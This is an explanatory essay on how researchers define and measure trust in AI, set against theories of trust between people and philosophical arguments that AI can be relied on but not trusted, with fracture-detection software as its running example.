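# Defining trust in AI: the disagreement, and how it bears on interpersonal trust and users' mental models

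## What the dispute over "trust in AI" is about

Researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology, philosophy and computer science study trust in artificial intelligence: when people come to depend on it, whether they have good reason to, and how an observer could tell. A typical experiment presents a person with advice from an AI system and measures their trust, either with a questionnaire or by counting how often they follow the advice. The researchers who run these experiments disagree about what they are measuring.

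A doctor on a night shift in an emergency department is looking at an X-ray to decide whether a patient's wrist is broken. Misread fractures are the most common diagnostic error in emergency departments and the leading cause of successful legal claims over emergency care, according to a trial protocol, *Systematic assessment of the medical utility of radiology and diagnostic Artificial Intelligence*. Yet resident doctors or nurse practitioners often do the first reading, in busy and distracting surroundings. This doctor's hospital has bought software to help find fractures. Jul, Dybdahl and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Clinical Value in Relation to Implementation and Use*, describe how one such tool works in two Danish emergency departments. The clinician opens the images as usual and scrolls to the last page, where a copy of the X-ray shows a red box around any fracture the algorithm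 has detected.

Suppose the software marks a wrist X-ray with a red box and the doctor puts the wrist in plaster. She may do so because she thinks the software is accurate. She may feel at ease with it without having much of an opinion about its accuracy. She may follow it out of habit. Or she may follow it because the hospital requires her to, while privately thinking the money should have been spent on another radiologist. Published work uses "trust" for her opinion, her feeling and her habit of following. Using several terms helps because an observer can't tell a doctor who only obeys the rule from one who follows the software gladly.

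### Sorting the terms

Philosophers usually treat trust as a relation with three parts. Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, lists them as a trustor, a trustee (which can be a person or a thing), and something the trustor expects the trustee to do. Here the doctor is the trustor, the software is the trustee, and she expects it to read this wrist correctly.

People tend to ask whether someone "trusts AI" without saying what task the AI is expected to do, which causes problems because trust in the same tool can depend on the task. The tool in the Danish departments covers the limbs, shoulders, pelvis and ribs of patients aged two and over, but not the spine, according to NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies to help detect fractures on X-rays* (2025), guidance from the body that advises the National Health Service in England. A doctor may therefore have good reason to trust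 it to find a wrist fracture but no reason to trust it on the spine. Wood makes a similar point about a lethal drone, which peacekeepers may find untrustworthy and a regular army unit trustworthy.

AI researchers most often borrow their definition of *trust* from a 2004 paper on automation by John Lee and Katrina See. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help with the trustor's goals in a situation where the outcome is uncertain and the trustor is vulnerable, meaning that the trustor has something to lose. The doctor is vulnerable because a missed fracture harms her patient and may bring a claim against her hospital. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) adopts this definition partly because it is so widespread. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Alon Jacovi and colleagues add that the trustor must understand that the output could be wrong. On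 their account, a doctor convinced that the software cannot err does not trust it.

*Trustworthiness* belongs to the trustee. The software is trustworthy on wrists if it finds the breaks that are there and leaves sound bones unmarked, whether or not doctors like it. *Perceived trustworthiness* is the doctor's judgement of the software's trustworthiness, which may be mistaken. *Trust in AI* (2024) gives the example of a user who is won over by an attractive interface, and whose trust therefore doesn't depend on the model's accuracy. Vereschak, Bailly and Caramiaux (2021) argue in *How to Evaluate Trust in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* that even a sound judgement is not yet trust, because holding a belief about someone's merits doesn't put the believer at risk. The doctor may be impressed by the software's accuracy figures, but she has nothing at stake until there is a patient.

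*Reliance* is behaviour. The doctor relies on the software when she acts on its output, whatever she feels about it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person may have little trust in a system and still have to rely on it. She might also trust the software but not rely on it, because the result arrived after she had sent the patient home. She over-relies if she accepts a red box drawn around a healthy bone, and under-relies if she dismisses a correct one. Appropriate reliance means telling correct output from incorrect output and acting accordingly.

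*Confidence* has two uses in this literature. Vereschak and colleagues reserve the word for positive expectations where little is at stake. For example, a doctor might accept the software's reading of an X-ray of a little toe that will get the same strapping whether or not it is broken. She has confidence in the software, but this hardly counts as trust. Other studies use the word for the doctor's confidence in her own reading, which the Danish survey measured separately from her trust in the algorithm. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) points out that whether people rely on a system at the right moments depends partly on this self-confidence.

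*In Generative AI We (Dis)Trust?* (2025) describes *distrust* as active suspicion, an expectation that the trustee will fail, deceive or do harm. This is more than a lack of trust. A doctor on her first day, who has never seen the software, neither trusts nor distrusts it. Some researchers place trust and distrust at opposite ends of one scale, but Vereschak and colleagues report that the field has lately moved towards treating them as two separate attitudes that a person can hold at once. That seems plausible for the doctor, who may count on the software when it draws a box but suspect it has missed hairline cracks when it draws none.

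### What a study can observe

Psychologists call trust a *construct*, meaning a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. Anxiety and intelligence are also constructs. An *operationalisation* is the concrete question, scale or behaviour that stands in for the construct in a particular study. Jul and colleagues operationalised trust as agreement with the statement that one trusts the algorithm to detect fractures correctly. Another team might have preferred to count how often clinicians went along with the red box, but this wasn't possible in the Danish hospitals because there was no way to know whether a clinician had used the algorithm in a given case. The two measures would sometimes disagree. For example, a doctor who follows the software only because of a hospital rule would score low on the statement and high on the count.

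A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works and when it will succeed or fail. The doctor might believe that the software was trained on a great many X-rays, that it processes the image but has no information about where the patient says it hurts, and that it is better on wrists than on ribs. Some of these beliefs may be false. Her picture is useful if it lets her guess which red boxes deserve a second look, even if it doesn't resemble an engineer's description of the software.

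*Explainable AI* refers to methods that show people why a model gave an output, and to the research field that studies them. If a model marks a place on an X-ray with a red box but gives no reason, an explanation might add the features of the image that most influenced the result, or similar X-rays from earlier patients whose diagnosis is known. Much of the field's interest in trust comes from what Benk, Tolmeijer and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of Measuring Trust in AI*, call its working hypothesis. The hypothesis is that explanations improve people's understanding of a model, and that better understanding leads to trust, proper use and wider adoption.

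### Three disagreements

Benk and colleagues say that researchers have not agreed on how to define trust in AI, how it relates to trust between people, or how it relates to other basic constructs such as user understanding and mental models. Answering any one of these questions would leave the other two open.

Researchers disagree about what sort of thing trust is. *In AI We Trust?* (2019) finds that some definitions make it an attitude, some an intention and some a behaviour. In the emergency department, these would be the doctor's expectation about the red box, her readiness to act on it, and the act of putting the plaster on. Vereschak and colleagues counted eleven definitions in the experimental papers they reviewed, though most of the papers gave none. The definition a researcher chooses determines what counts as evidence. *In AI We Trust?* defines trust as an attitude, which allows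 its researchers to ask people about hypothetical situations. A researcher who defines trust as behaviour would have to watch somebody make a decision.

Even if everyone agreed that trust is an attitude, it would still be unclear whether the doctor has the same attitude to the software as to the senior radiologist she could phone instead. She counts on the radiologist to be good at the job, to admit doubt and to care what happens to the patient. *Trust in AI* holds that honesty and benevolence matter less when the trustee is an AI system, because such systems have no intentions, and that trust in them depends heavily on perceived ability. Wood, however, draws on work by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman to separate performance trust (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?), and argues that some machines call for both. A targeting system that reliably finds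 enemy vehicles but takes no account of the civilians standing next to them meets the standard for performance trust but not for moral trust.

AI researchers also can't borrow a definition from research on trust between people because, as Benk and colleagues concede, that field has no agreed definition either. Trust in AI may also involve more than two parties. When the doctor turns the screen round and discusses the red box with the patient, the patient might be trusting the doctor, the software, or the doctor using the software. Benk and colleagues describe a nearly identical scene in an orthopaedic clinic and ask who trusts whom, or what.

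Researchers also disagree about how trust relates to understanding. The working hypothesis of explainable AI is that understanding is a cause of trust. Other researchers treat it as a part of trust. According to *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026), Maria Madsen and Shirley Gregor divide trust in automation into five components, one of which is how understandable the system seems to the user. *A Mental Model Based Framework of Trust* (2023) goes further and describes a person's trust in terms of their mental model of the system, together with expectations about how best to do the task. One could also argue that people rely on trust where they lack understanding. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust between people as a way of coping with uncertainty about what the other person will do, and a doctor who could check every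 step of the software's working would have less of that uncertainty.

These positions lead to different interpretations of the same experiment. Suppose a study gives doctors explanations, and their scores for understanding and trust both rise. If understanding is a cause of trust, the study may have found evidence of that effect. But if the trust questionnaire includes questions about understanding, the two scores rise together partly because they measure the same thing. Nor is a rise in trust always desirable, since a doctor who learns that the software does poorly on children's bones should trust it less for children.

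### Trust as a stated goal

The dispute has practical consequences because people try to produce trust in AI as well as study it. Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026) suggest in *From resistance to reliance* that the central question in radiology might now be whether radiologists are willing to trust AI and use its recommendations appropriately, rather than whether AI outperforms them. Trust and appropriate use are separate goals and can require different actions. A company that wants doctors to feel trust can work on the interface and the brochure. *Measuring Perceived Trust in XAI-Assisted Decision-Making by Eliciting a Mental Model* (2023) stresses, following Jacovi and colleagues, that pursuing trust does not entail pursuing trustworthiness. To achieve appropriate reliance, a company may in some cases have to make doctors warier of its product.

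The same difficulty arises when evaluating AI tools. NICE allows four fracture-detection tools to be used in urgent care for two years while their makers gather evidence. One risk it names is that staff will over-rely on the tools and lose skill. It suggests that clinicians read the X-ray before they look at the AI result, and it asks hospitals for clear protocols on what to do when the two readings differ. A survey that found high trust among a hospital's doctors would not show whether they were over-relying on the tools.

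Legislators also use the language of trust. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, has trust in its title, which CSET translates as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The European Union's AI Act lists the uptake of trustworthy AI among its purposes. Wood objects that the Act has no systematic account of trust and refers instead to guidelines that an expert group wrote for the European Commission. Under those guidelines, *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. A system and its makers could meet all these demands without anyone trusting the system. The guidelines also define trust, in a passage that Wood quotes and finds too thin. They adopt a definition from earlier literature, in which trust is a set of beliefs about the trustee, a willingness to depend on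 another party in a risky situation, or some combination of these. This leaves undecided whether trust is a belief or an intention.

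## How theories of trust between people were adapted to machines

Psychologists and management researchers studied trust between people long before anyone asked about trust in AI, but they never settled on a definition. According to InterPARES Trust, a research project on digital records, the marketing scholar Sandro Castaldo compiled more than 300 definitions and in 2007 tabulated the 72 most significant. In 2010, Castaldo and two colleagues analysed the wording of definitions from leading journals in marketing, strategy and organisation and found five recurring parts. Pasquini's *A Rubik's Cube Called Trust* lists them: the parties, the kind of thing trust is (a willingness, an expectation or an attitude), the actions it concerns, its consequences, and the circumstances, which usually involve uncertainty. Researchers choose different versions of each part, so two studies of "trust" can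 be about quite different things.

Later work is no more consistent in how it defines trust. Of the 56 papers covered in *The relationship between trust and humility*, a systematic review, 50 defined trust, but few did so in the same way. The most common element, found in 17 of them, was a willingness to be vulnerable. Harrison McKnight and Chervany had already complained in *The Meanings of Trust*, in the 1990s, that the confusion over definitions made studies of trust hard to compare. Researchers who wanted a theory of trust for machines therefore had to choose one, and many chose a 1995 model based on the willingness to be vulnerable.

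### Ability, benevolence and integrity

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) tried to explain why one person at work trusts another. They define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the party will do something important to the trustor, whether or not the trustor can monitor or control them. When the emergency department doctor is unsure about a wrist X-ray and phones a senior radiologist, she trusts him in this sense if she is willing to send the patient home on his word.

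How much she trusts the radiologist depends partly on her *propensity to trust*, a general readiness to trust others that varies from person to person. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a stable trait and link it to personality, early experience and culture. On her first night in the hospital, when she knows nothing about him, her trust depends mostly on this propensity.

Once she knows more, her trust also depends on three judgements about him. *Ability* is skill in a particular domain, so she may rate him highly on bones and poorly on talking to frightened parents. *Benevolence* is wanting to do good to the trustor for reasons other than profit. The paper's example is a mentor who helps a protégé without obligation or reward. *Integrity* is keeping to principles that the trustor finds acceptable, so someone whose only principle is to make money lacks it unless the trustor shares that principle.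 A footnote in the paper cites a similar list in Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, where listeners judge a speaker by intelligence, character and goodwill.

Mayer and colleagues hold that judgements of ability, benevolence and integrity are related but can vary separately. A well-meaning mentor with poor political sense may tell the wrong person about a protégé's mistake. An able and honest manager with no attachment to a particular employee may use what the employee confides for the good of the company. A manager who looks after one favourite at everyone else's expense is benevolent towards the favourite but has little integrity.

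The doctor acts on the radiologist's word only if her trust in him outweighs the risk she sees in the case. Mayer and colleagues call this action *risk-taking in relationship* and distinguish it from trust, which involves no risk until someone acts on it. With the same trust in the radiologist, she might accept his reading of a finger over the phone but ask him to come down and look at a child's elbow. The outcome then changes her opinion of him. If the patient comes back a week later with a displaced fracture, she will think less of his ability, or of his integrity if she learns that he never opened the image.

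Mayer and colleagues also expected integrity to matter most early in a relationship and benevolence to matter more as it went on. Their reason was that a newcomer can learn about a colleague's integrity from other people, but evidence of the colleague's benevolence towards the newcomer takes longer to gather.

The model has some support from the workplace. *The Effect of the Performance Appraisal System on Trust for Management* (Mayer and Davis, 1999) tracked employees' trust in top management for 14 months, while their employer introduced a more acceptable appraisal system. Trust rose, and employees' judgements of management's ability, benevolence and integrity statistically explained the link between their views of the appraisals and their trust.

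Two of the model's restrictions cause problems when the trustee is a machine. First, predictability is not enough for trust. A boss who always punishes people for bringing bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust him with it. Second, the trustee must be an identifiable party whom the trustor perceives as acting "with volition". According to Mayer and colleagues, a farmer who plants a crop takes a risk on the rain but does not trust the weather. On a strict reading, a doctor who follows the fracture software also takes a risk without trusting it. But a user who believes a chatbot has intentions would meet the condition even if it has none, because the definition requires only that the trustor perceive volition.

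### Evidence and attachment

*Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations* (McAllister, 1995), another influential account from the same year, defines trust as the extent to which a person is confident in another's words, actions and decisions and willing to act on them. It divides trust differently, according to its basis. *Cognition-based trust* rests on evidence that the other person is reliable and competent, such as a track record or a professional qualification. *Affect-based trust* rests on an emotional bond in which each person cares about the other's welfare.

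McAllister wrote eleven questionnaire items to measure the two forms and gave them to 194 managers and professionals, who answered about a particular colleague. Respondents scored higher on cognition-based trust when they agreed that they could rely on the colleague not to make their job harder through careless work, and higher on affect-based trust when they agreed that both people would feel a loss if one of them moved to another post.

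Affect-based trust depends on what the trustor believes about the other person's motives. If a colleague helps with something outside his job and gets no reward, his help is hard to attribute to duty or self-interest, so it looks like care. McAllister argues that people usually need some cognition-based trust in a colleague before they see his help this way, because help from someone with no record of reliability may look like ingratiation. Once affect-based trust has formed, it can persist even when the evidence that led to it no longer holds.

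The distinction has practical consequences between people. *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions* compared people's intentions to rely on someone and to disclose things to them. High cognition-based trust could mostly substitute for high affect-based trust for reliance, but not for disclosure. For example, the doctor might act on the reading of a brilliant radiologist she dislikes, but not tell him about the fracture she missed last week. McAllister's way of measuring the distinction is more doubtful. According to Psych Safety's page on *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust*, Legood and colleagues advise researchers who study affect-based trust not to use his definitions or scales, because they do not separate the two bases adequately. The advice comes from their 2023 review and meta-analysis.

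The two 1995 papers also disagree about whether judging someone competent is part of trust or a cause of it. In one questionnaire item, McAllister asks whether respondents see any reason to doubt a colleague's competence, and he counts the answer as a measure of trust. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, the same answer would measure perceived ability, which is a cause of trust, and a researcher would still have to ask whether the respondent was willing to be vulnerable to the colleague. Researchers who later wrote questionnaires about machines adopted the vocabulary of these papers without resolving this ambiguity.

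### From colleagues to controllers

Bonnie Muir's work from the late 1980s and the 1990s was one of the earliest to apply accounts of interpersonal trust to machines, specifically to operators' trust in the automatic controllers they supervised. One of these accounts, from research by John Rempel and colleagues on close relationships, distinguished a partner's dependability from the faith one has in them. In Muir's experiments, participants ran a simulated milk pasteurisation plant and could either leave a pump to its automatic controller or run it by hand. Muir and Neville Moray found that operators used the controller more when they trusted it, and that their trust depended mainly on how competent they thought it was. Faith in a pump controller had to mean something narrower than faith in a spouse, roughly the belief that it would cope with conditions the operator had not yet seen.

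John Lee and Moray then described trust in automation in terms of performance, process and purpose, and Lee and See used the same three terms in their 2004 paper. Choung, David and Ross (2022), in *Trust in AI and Its Role in the Acceptance of AI Technologies*, match these to ability, integrity and benevolence, respectively. *Performance* is how well and how reliably the automation works. *Process* is whether how it works suits the user's goals. A doctor using software that detects fractures might ask whether it responds to the bone or to an incidental mark on the image. *Purpose* is why the designers built it. The doctor may wonder whether the company's main aim was to catch missed fractures or to save hospitals the cost of a radiologist.

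Lee and See changed both the definition of trust and its supporting dimensions. They define trust as an attitude, which comes one step before the willingness that Mayer and colleagues call trust. A doctor, for example, may expect software to help and still not be willing to depend on it. Writers on AI easily confuse the two definitions. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) credits Lee and See with defining trust as willingness to be vulnerable to an automated system, although that willingness comes from Mayer and colleagues' 1995 model.

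McKnight and colleagues made a separate adaptation for technology in general in 2011. According to Choung and colleagues, McKnight started from the premise that a person is a moral agent, whereas technology has neither volition nor moral agency. The adaptation replaced ability with *functionality* (what the technology can do), integrity with *reliability* (that it operates consistently), and benevolence with *helpfulness* (that it is useful to its user).

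Roger Mayer has since helped to revise his own categories of ability, benevolence and integrity. In *A call for transdisciplinary trust research in the artificial intelligence era*, which Mayer co-wrote, Krueger, Riedl and colleagues (2025) state that the three categories need reinterpreting because AI systems lack intentions, emotional states and moral agency. They treat ability as technical performance that data can demonstrate. They associate benevolence with privacy and fairness, and integrity with explainability and accountability. On their account, people have to bring about benevolence and integrity through design, ethical programming and regulation, because neither is an intrinsic property of an AI system.

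The table sets these versions side by side. Its first column follows the two 1995 papers, and its fourth follows the 2025 reinterpretation.

| In a person | In automation (Lee and See) | In technology (McKnight) | In an AI system | What the machine version leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: skill in a particular domain | Performance: how well and how reliably it works | Functionality: what it is capable of | Accuracy, safety, reliability, robustness | Very little |
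| Integrity: keeping to principles the trustor accepts | Process: how well its way of working suits the user's goals | Reliability: consistent operation | Explainability and accountability | The trustee's choice to keep its word when breaking it would pay |
| Benevolence: wanting good for the trustor, profit aside | Purpose: why the designers built it | Helpfulness: being useful to the user | Privacy and fairness | The trustee's own motives, and its attachment to this trustor |
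| Affect-based trust: mutual care and concern | No separate dimension | No separate dimension | No separate dimension | The trustee's half of the bond |

Ability carries over to machines almost unchanged. Haritz and colleagues agree that it translates reasonably well, and add that benevolence and integrity "sit uneasily" with software that is not an agent. The parts of the 1995 model that concern the trustor also carry over fairly easily. A doctor can be more or less inclined to trust machines in general, can find one case riskier than another, and can change her mind about the software after it misses a fracture.

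Benevolence changes most, because it now concerns a different party. The radiologist's goodwill is his own, but the software's purpose comes from the people who designed it, so a doctor who distrusts that purpose distrusts a company. Krueger and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether people who evaluate an AI system are judging the system, its developer or both. Survey questions can add to this ambiguity. Choung and colleagues first measured trust in voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa by asking 312 American students four questions. One was about whether the assistant offers information and service in the user's best interest, two were about privacy and personal data, and the last was about whether the authorities effectively control the companies that provide the service. A student could give that last question a high score because they trusted a regulator.

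The terms for people and machines also correspond less neatly than a table suggests, as reliability shows. McKnight makes reliability the counterpart of integrity, whereas Lee and See count it as part of performance, the counterpart of ability. Both choices make sense, since a reliable colleague turns up when he said he would, which reflects on his character, while a reliable pump seldom breaks down. When a machine talks and makes what sound like promises, it is hard to know which sense of "reliable" a respondent has in mind.

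Research on trust in machines kept the emotional side of trust. Choung and colleagues describe a 2020 review by Ella Glikson and Anita Woolley that divides trust in AI into cognitive and emotional trust, much as McAllister had divided trust in colleagues. The review links cognitive trust to factors including transparency and reliability, and emotional trust to how human-like the system seems. McAllister's affect-based trust, however, is mutual. A person may well feel a loss when a company withdraws a chatbot, but a questionnaire item about both parties feeling a loss no longer applies.

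The machine versions may not always be the right ones to use. In a 2015 study that Choung and colleagues cite, Nancy Lankton, McKnight and John Tripp compared questions written for people with questions written for technology. For technologies that seemed more human, the questions about people predicted the relevant outcomes better. This suggests that the choice of theory should depend on the system. Questions about performance and functionality may suit a tool that draws a red box on an X-ray, while a conversational assistant may call for questions about honesty and care, at least if the aim is to predict what its users will do.

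### Do people make the same distinctions about machines?

All these mappings assume that people judge machines by the same three qualities they use to judge colleagues. Choung and colleagues tested this in April 2021 by surveying 640 people in the United States, recruited to match the census on age, gender and race. The researchers wrote eleven statements about "smart technologies" to cover benevolence, integrity and competence, and respondents rated their agreement with each.

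The researchers then ran a *factor analysis*, a method for finding groups of statements whose answers rise and fall together. If people who agree with one statement in a group tend to agree with the others, a single underlying quantity, called a *factor*, may explain the pattern. Each statement's *loading* on a factor measures how closely answers to it follow that factor. A loading near 1 means very closely, and a loading near 0 means hardly at all.

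Choung and colleagues found two factors, not the three that should have appeared if respondents had made the distinctions in the 1995 model. The statements about benevolence and integrity formed one factor, which they named *human-like trust*. It included the statements that smart technologies care about our well-being (loading .92) and that they are truthful in their dealings (.79). The competence statements formed the other, *functionality trust*, with "Smart technologies are reliable" at .92 and "dependable" at .84. Choung and colleagues had classed those two words under competence from the start, so the high loadings fit Lee and See's placement of reliability better than McKnight's. The statement about keeping commitments and delivering on promises was the least clear fit. It loaded .60 on human-like trust and .29 on functionality trust, perhaps because a device that delivers on its promises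 also works.

Scores for human-like trust and functionality trust overlapped considerably, correlating at .75, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Both predicted whether people intended to use smart technologies, though functionality trust had a somewhat larger total effect (.42 against .36). As Choung and colleagues acknowledge, the data are correlational, so they cannot show that either kind of trust causes people to use a device.

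Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) used the same trust scale in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, a study of whether Americans would resist arguments from a Chinese chatbot. They introduced 403 adults in the United States to a new model, presented as either the American "DiscoveryAI" or the Chinese "ZhengheAI". Participants filled in the trust scale and then debated government surveillance or social media with the chatbot for three rounds. The chatbot was always OpenAI's GPT-4o, instructed to argue against the participant's opinion.

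Before analysing trust, Liu and colleagues checked whether the scale measured two things or three. Statistical models with two and three factors fitted the answers almost equally well (.955 and .957 on an index where 1 is a perfect fit). But benevolence and integrity correlated at .966 in the three-factor model, so they chose the two-factor model, which combines the two into a single dimension, human-like trust.

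### What a correlation of .966 means

The figure of .966 is a latent correlation, an estimate of how closely two underlying quantities are related after allowing for noise in individual answers. It means that how benevolent a participant thought the chatbot was predicts almost exactly how much integrity they thought it had. The two share about 93 per cent of their variation (.966 squared).

Liu and colleagues tested whether benevolence and integrity were distinct by applying the common rule that a dimension should be more closely tied to its own questions than to another dimension. The tie to its own questions was .814 for benevolence and .899 for integrity, both lower than the .966 correlation between the two, so the scale failed the test. McAllister had found a similar overlap between measures in a 1995 study of trust between people, using a different check. He forced the correlation between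 two measures to be exactly 1 and looked at whether the model then fitted the data worse, which would indicate that the measures were distinct. Cognition-based and affect-based trust passed. Cognition-based trust and a measure of how much people monitored and guarded against a colleague did not, so McAllister dropped the monitoring measure.

A correlation this high means that the scale did not separate benevolence from integrity among these participants, but the two may still be distinct. In a primary school, pupils' ages and year groups correlate almost perfectly, yet they differ for a child who has repeated a year. Each participant in the Norwegian study rated one chatbot, and nobody rated a chatbot that was honest but indifferent to the user, or one that was kind but told comforting lies. People might easily tell benevolence from integrity in a study that included such chatbots.

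The timing of the questions also matters. Participants rated the chatbot after reading one paragraph about it and before talking to it, when Mayer and colleagues would expect them to have almost no evidence of benevolence. A person asked whether a stranger is kind and whether the stranger is honest may well answer both questions from the same vague impression. Choung's respondents had even less basis for telling kindness from honesty, because they were judging an entire category of consumer goods. It would be better to test people who had used one assistant every day for a year.

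The wording of the statements may have contributed to the merger of benevolence and integrity. Liu and colleagues found that two of the benevolence statements overlapped in meaning and phrasing, and they adjusted their final model to allow for it. A more serious limitation is that neither study asked the same people to rate a human using the same statements. Without that comparison, the merger does not show that trust in machines differs from trust in people. The same merger might appear if respondents rated a radiologist they had never met.

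Both scales also omit trust as the 1995 model defines it, since none of their eleven statements is about the respondent's willingness to depend on the technology when something is at stake. Statements such as "Smart technologies work well" describe the trustee, so in that model's terms they measure perceived trustworthiness. The factor analyses are therefore evidence about how people judge machines, and only indirectly about whether they trust them.

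### One distinction that holds up better

The division between human-like and functionality trust has stronger support, because Liu and colleagues changed one without changing the other. Participants who believed the chatbot was Chinese rated it lower on human-like trust than those who believed it was American, a modest difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Functionality trust was nearly identical in the two groups. If both scores simply reflected how much people liked the product, the chatbot's supposed nationality should have affected both.

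Functionality trust and human-like trust may even have opposite effects on how far a chatbot changes people's views. Among participants who discussed surveillance with the "Chinese" chatbot, those with more functionality trust moved further towards its position, while those with more human-like trust moved less. This was one of four conditions, and Liu and colleagues call the pattern tentative, so it would need to be replicated before anyone relied on it.

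Despite the lower human-like trust, the label made no detectable difference to persuasion, and participants moved on average about ten points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale. Judgements of a chatbot's character may matter little in a debate, where the listener can assess the arguments directly. The stakes may also have been too low. In the 1995 model, trust affects what people do when they have something to lose, and participants risked little by changing their minds about social media in an online study.

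It is again unclear whom people are judging. The label changed the chatbot's name and its company's nationality, but not its described abilities. Participants may have doubted the goodwill of the software, of a Chinese company or of the Chinese state, and any of these doubts would appear on the scale as lower human-like trust in the chatbot.

Interviews can sometimes clarify what a questionnaire score means. In *Exploring Teenagers' Trust in AI Chatbots*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 153 Chinese middle-school pupils with a scale that still has a benevolence dimension, which includes the statement that chatbots will act in the respondent's best interest. They also interviewed pupils, who mostly treated chatbots as tools for finding information and polishing their writing rather than as friends or companions. A pupil who agrees with the statement may think that the chatbot wishes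 her well, or she may mean that it usually helps with her homework, which in McKnight's terms is helpfulness and requires no motives.

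## Whether AI can be trusted or only relied on

Many philosophers would say that a pupil who counts on a chatbot for homework help relies on it but does not trust it. In their view, trust requires something more of the trustee than reliance does, and software cannot provide it. Some conclude that people who talk about "trust in AI" are either mistaken or talking about reliance.

### Betrayal and disappointment

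Most of this debate goes back to the distinction Annette Baier drew between trust and reliance in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Trusting someone means depending on their goodwill towards you, whereas merely relying on them may mean depending on their habits, fear or self-interest. Baier imagines a local shop where someone has deliberately poisoned food. People may keep shopping there because they have nowhere else to buy food, and they count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners. They still rely on their fellow shoppers to leave the food alone, but they no longer trust them.

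Trust and reliance also differ in what happens when they fail. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but they would have had no complaint against him. Someone who trusts can be "betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed".

If the senior radiologist tells the emergency department doctor that he has checked an X-ray when he has not, she has a grievance against him and can demand an apology. If the fracture software misses a break on that X-ray, she may be just as upset, but it would make no sense to demand an apology from the software.

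*Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that later philosophers mostly ignored Baier's words "or at least let down" and treated every breach of trust as a betrayal. This makes trust sound more dramatic than it usually is. A colleague who forgets to return a doctor's call lets her down without betraying her. But the milder phrase does not obviously help the case for trusting machines, because Baier says Kant's neighbours would not even have been let down.

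### What trust adds to reliance

Many philosophers accept that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what that factor is. Relying on someone's goodwill isn't enough for trust. A confidence trickster might rely on his victim's goodwill to get money out of her, but he doesn't trust her.

Richard Holton (1994) located the difference between trust and mere reliance in the trustor. He defined trust as reliance from a *participant stance*, the attitude people take towards those they deal with as persons. Someone who takes this stance is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails them and grateful if the person comes through. Cogley argues that this still doesn't solve the problem of the trickster. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, he solves it by requiring the trustor to believe that the other person owes them goodwill, because a trickster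 doesn't believe his victim owes him any.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* raises a puzzle for Baier and Holton. People can rely on someone for practical reasons, but trust does not seem to respond to such reasons. The doctor might decide to rely on a junior colleague because nobody else is on shift, but that gives her no reason to trust him. If trust does not respond to practical reasons, it is unclear how it could be a kind of reliance.

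Karen Jones (1996) described trust as an *affective attitude*, a feeling of optimism about someone's goodwill and competence. The trustor also expects that person to be moved by the thought of being counted on. The doctor expects the radiologist to take extra care partly because she has told him she is unsure. Jones later dropped the goodwill requirement. If goodwill means friendly feeling, the account rules out trust in strangers, and if it covers any positive motive, it explains very little. She kept the idea that a trustworthy person treats someone's dependence on them as a reason to act.

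For Katherine Hawley (2014), trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet that commitment. Trust therefore doesn't require warmth. A doctor can trust a radiologist who dislikes her if reading her X-rays is his job. On her account, the doctor neither trusts nor distrusts the hospital's cleaner to read them, because the cleaner never took on that task. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes Hawley's comparison between a person who carelessly breaks a vase left in their care and a shelf that collapses under one. The owner may reasonably feel betrayed by the person but not by the shelf.

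Russell Hardin (2002) gives a less demanding account of trust. He defines it as an expectation about what someone will do, grounded in that person's own interests. A trustee who wants the relationship to continue has a reason to take the trustor's interests into account, and Hardin describes the trustor's interests as *encapsulated* in the trustee's own. For example, a radiologist who will work with the emergency department for another ten years has a reason to read the department's images carefully, even if he feels no affection for anyone there.

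Critics reply that this describes only reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants to keep them around to fantasise about. He has an interest in the relationship and serves most of their interests, but the women would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive.

Hardin wrote that he "would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one whose program was meant to serve his interests. His account might seem the easiest to extend to machines, because it requires neither affection nor moral duty. But the automaton, even if it acted for his benefit, would have no interests of its own in which to encapsulate his.

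### The argument against trust in AI

In 2020 two philosophers used accounts like these to argue that AI is not a proper object of trust: Mark Ryan, in *In AI We Trust: Ethics, Artificial Intelligence, and Reliability*, and Joshua Hatherley, in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*. Their arguments differ in detail but have roughly the same structure, with three premises and two conclusions:

1. To trust someone is to rely on them and also to expect something further: that they have the right motives towards the trustor, or that they are answerable for doing what they ought to do.
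2. This further expectation is correct only if the trustee has motives or is a fair target of blame.
3. AI systems have no motives of their own and are not fair targets of blame.
4. Therefore, anyone who trusts an AI system in this sense is making a mistake.
5. Without the further expectation, only reliance is left. People who say they trust AI are therefore either making that mistake or saying that they rely on it.

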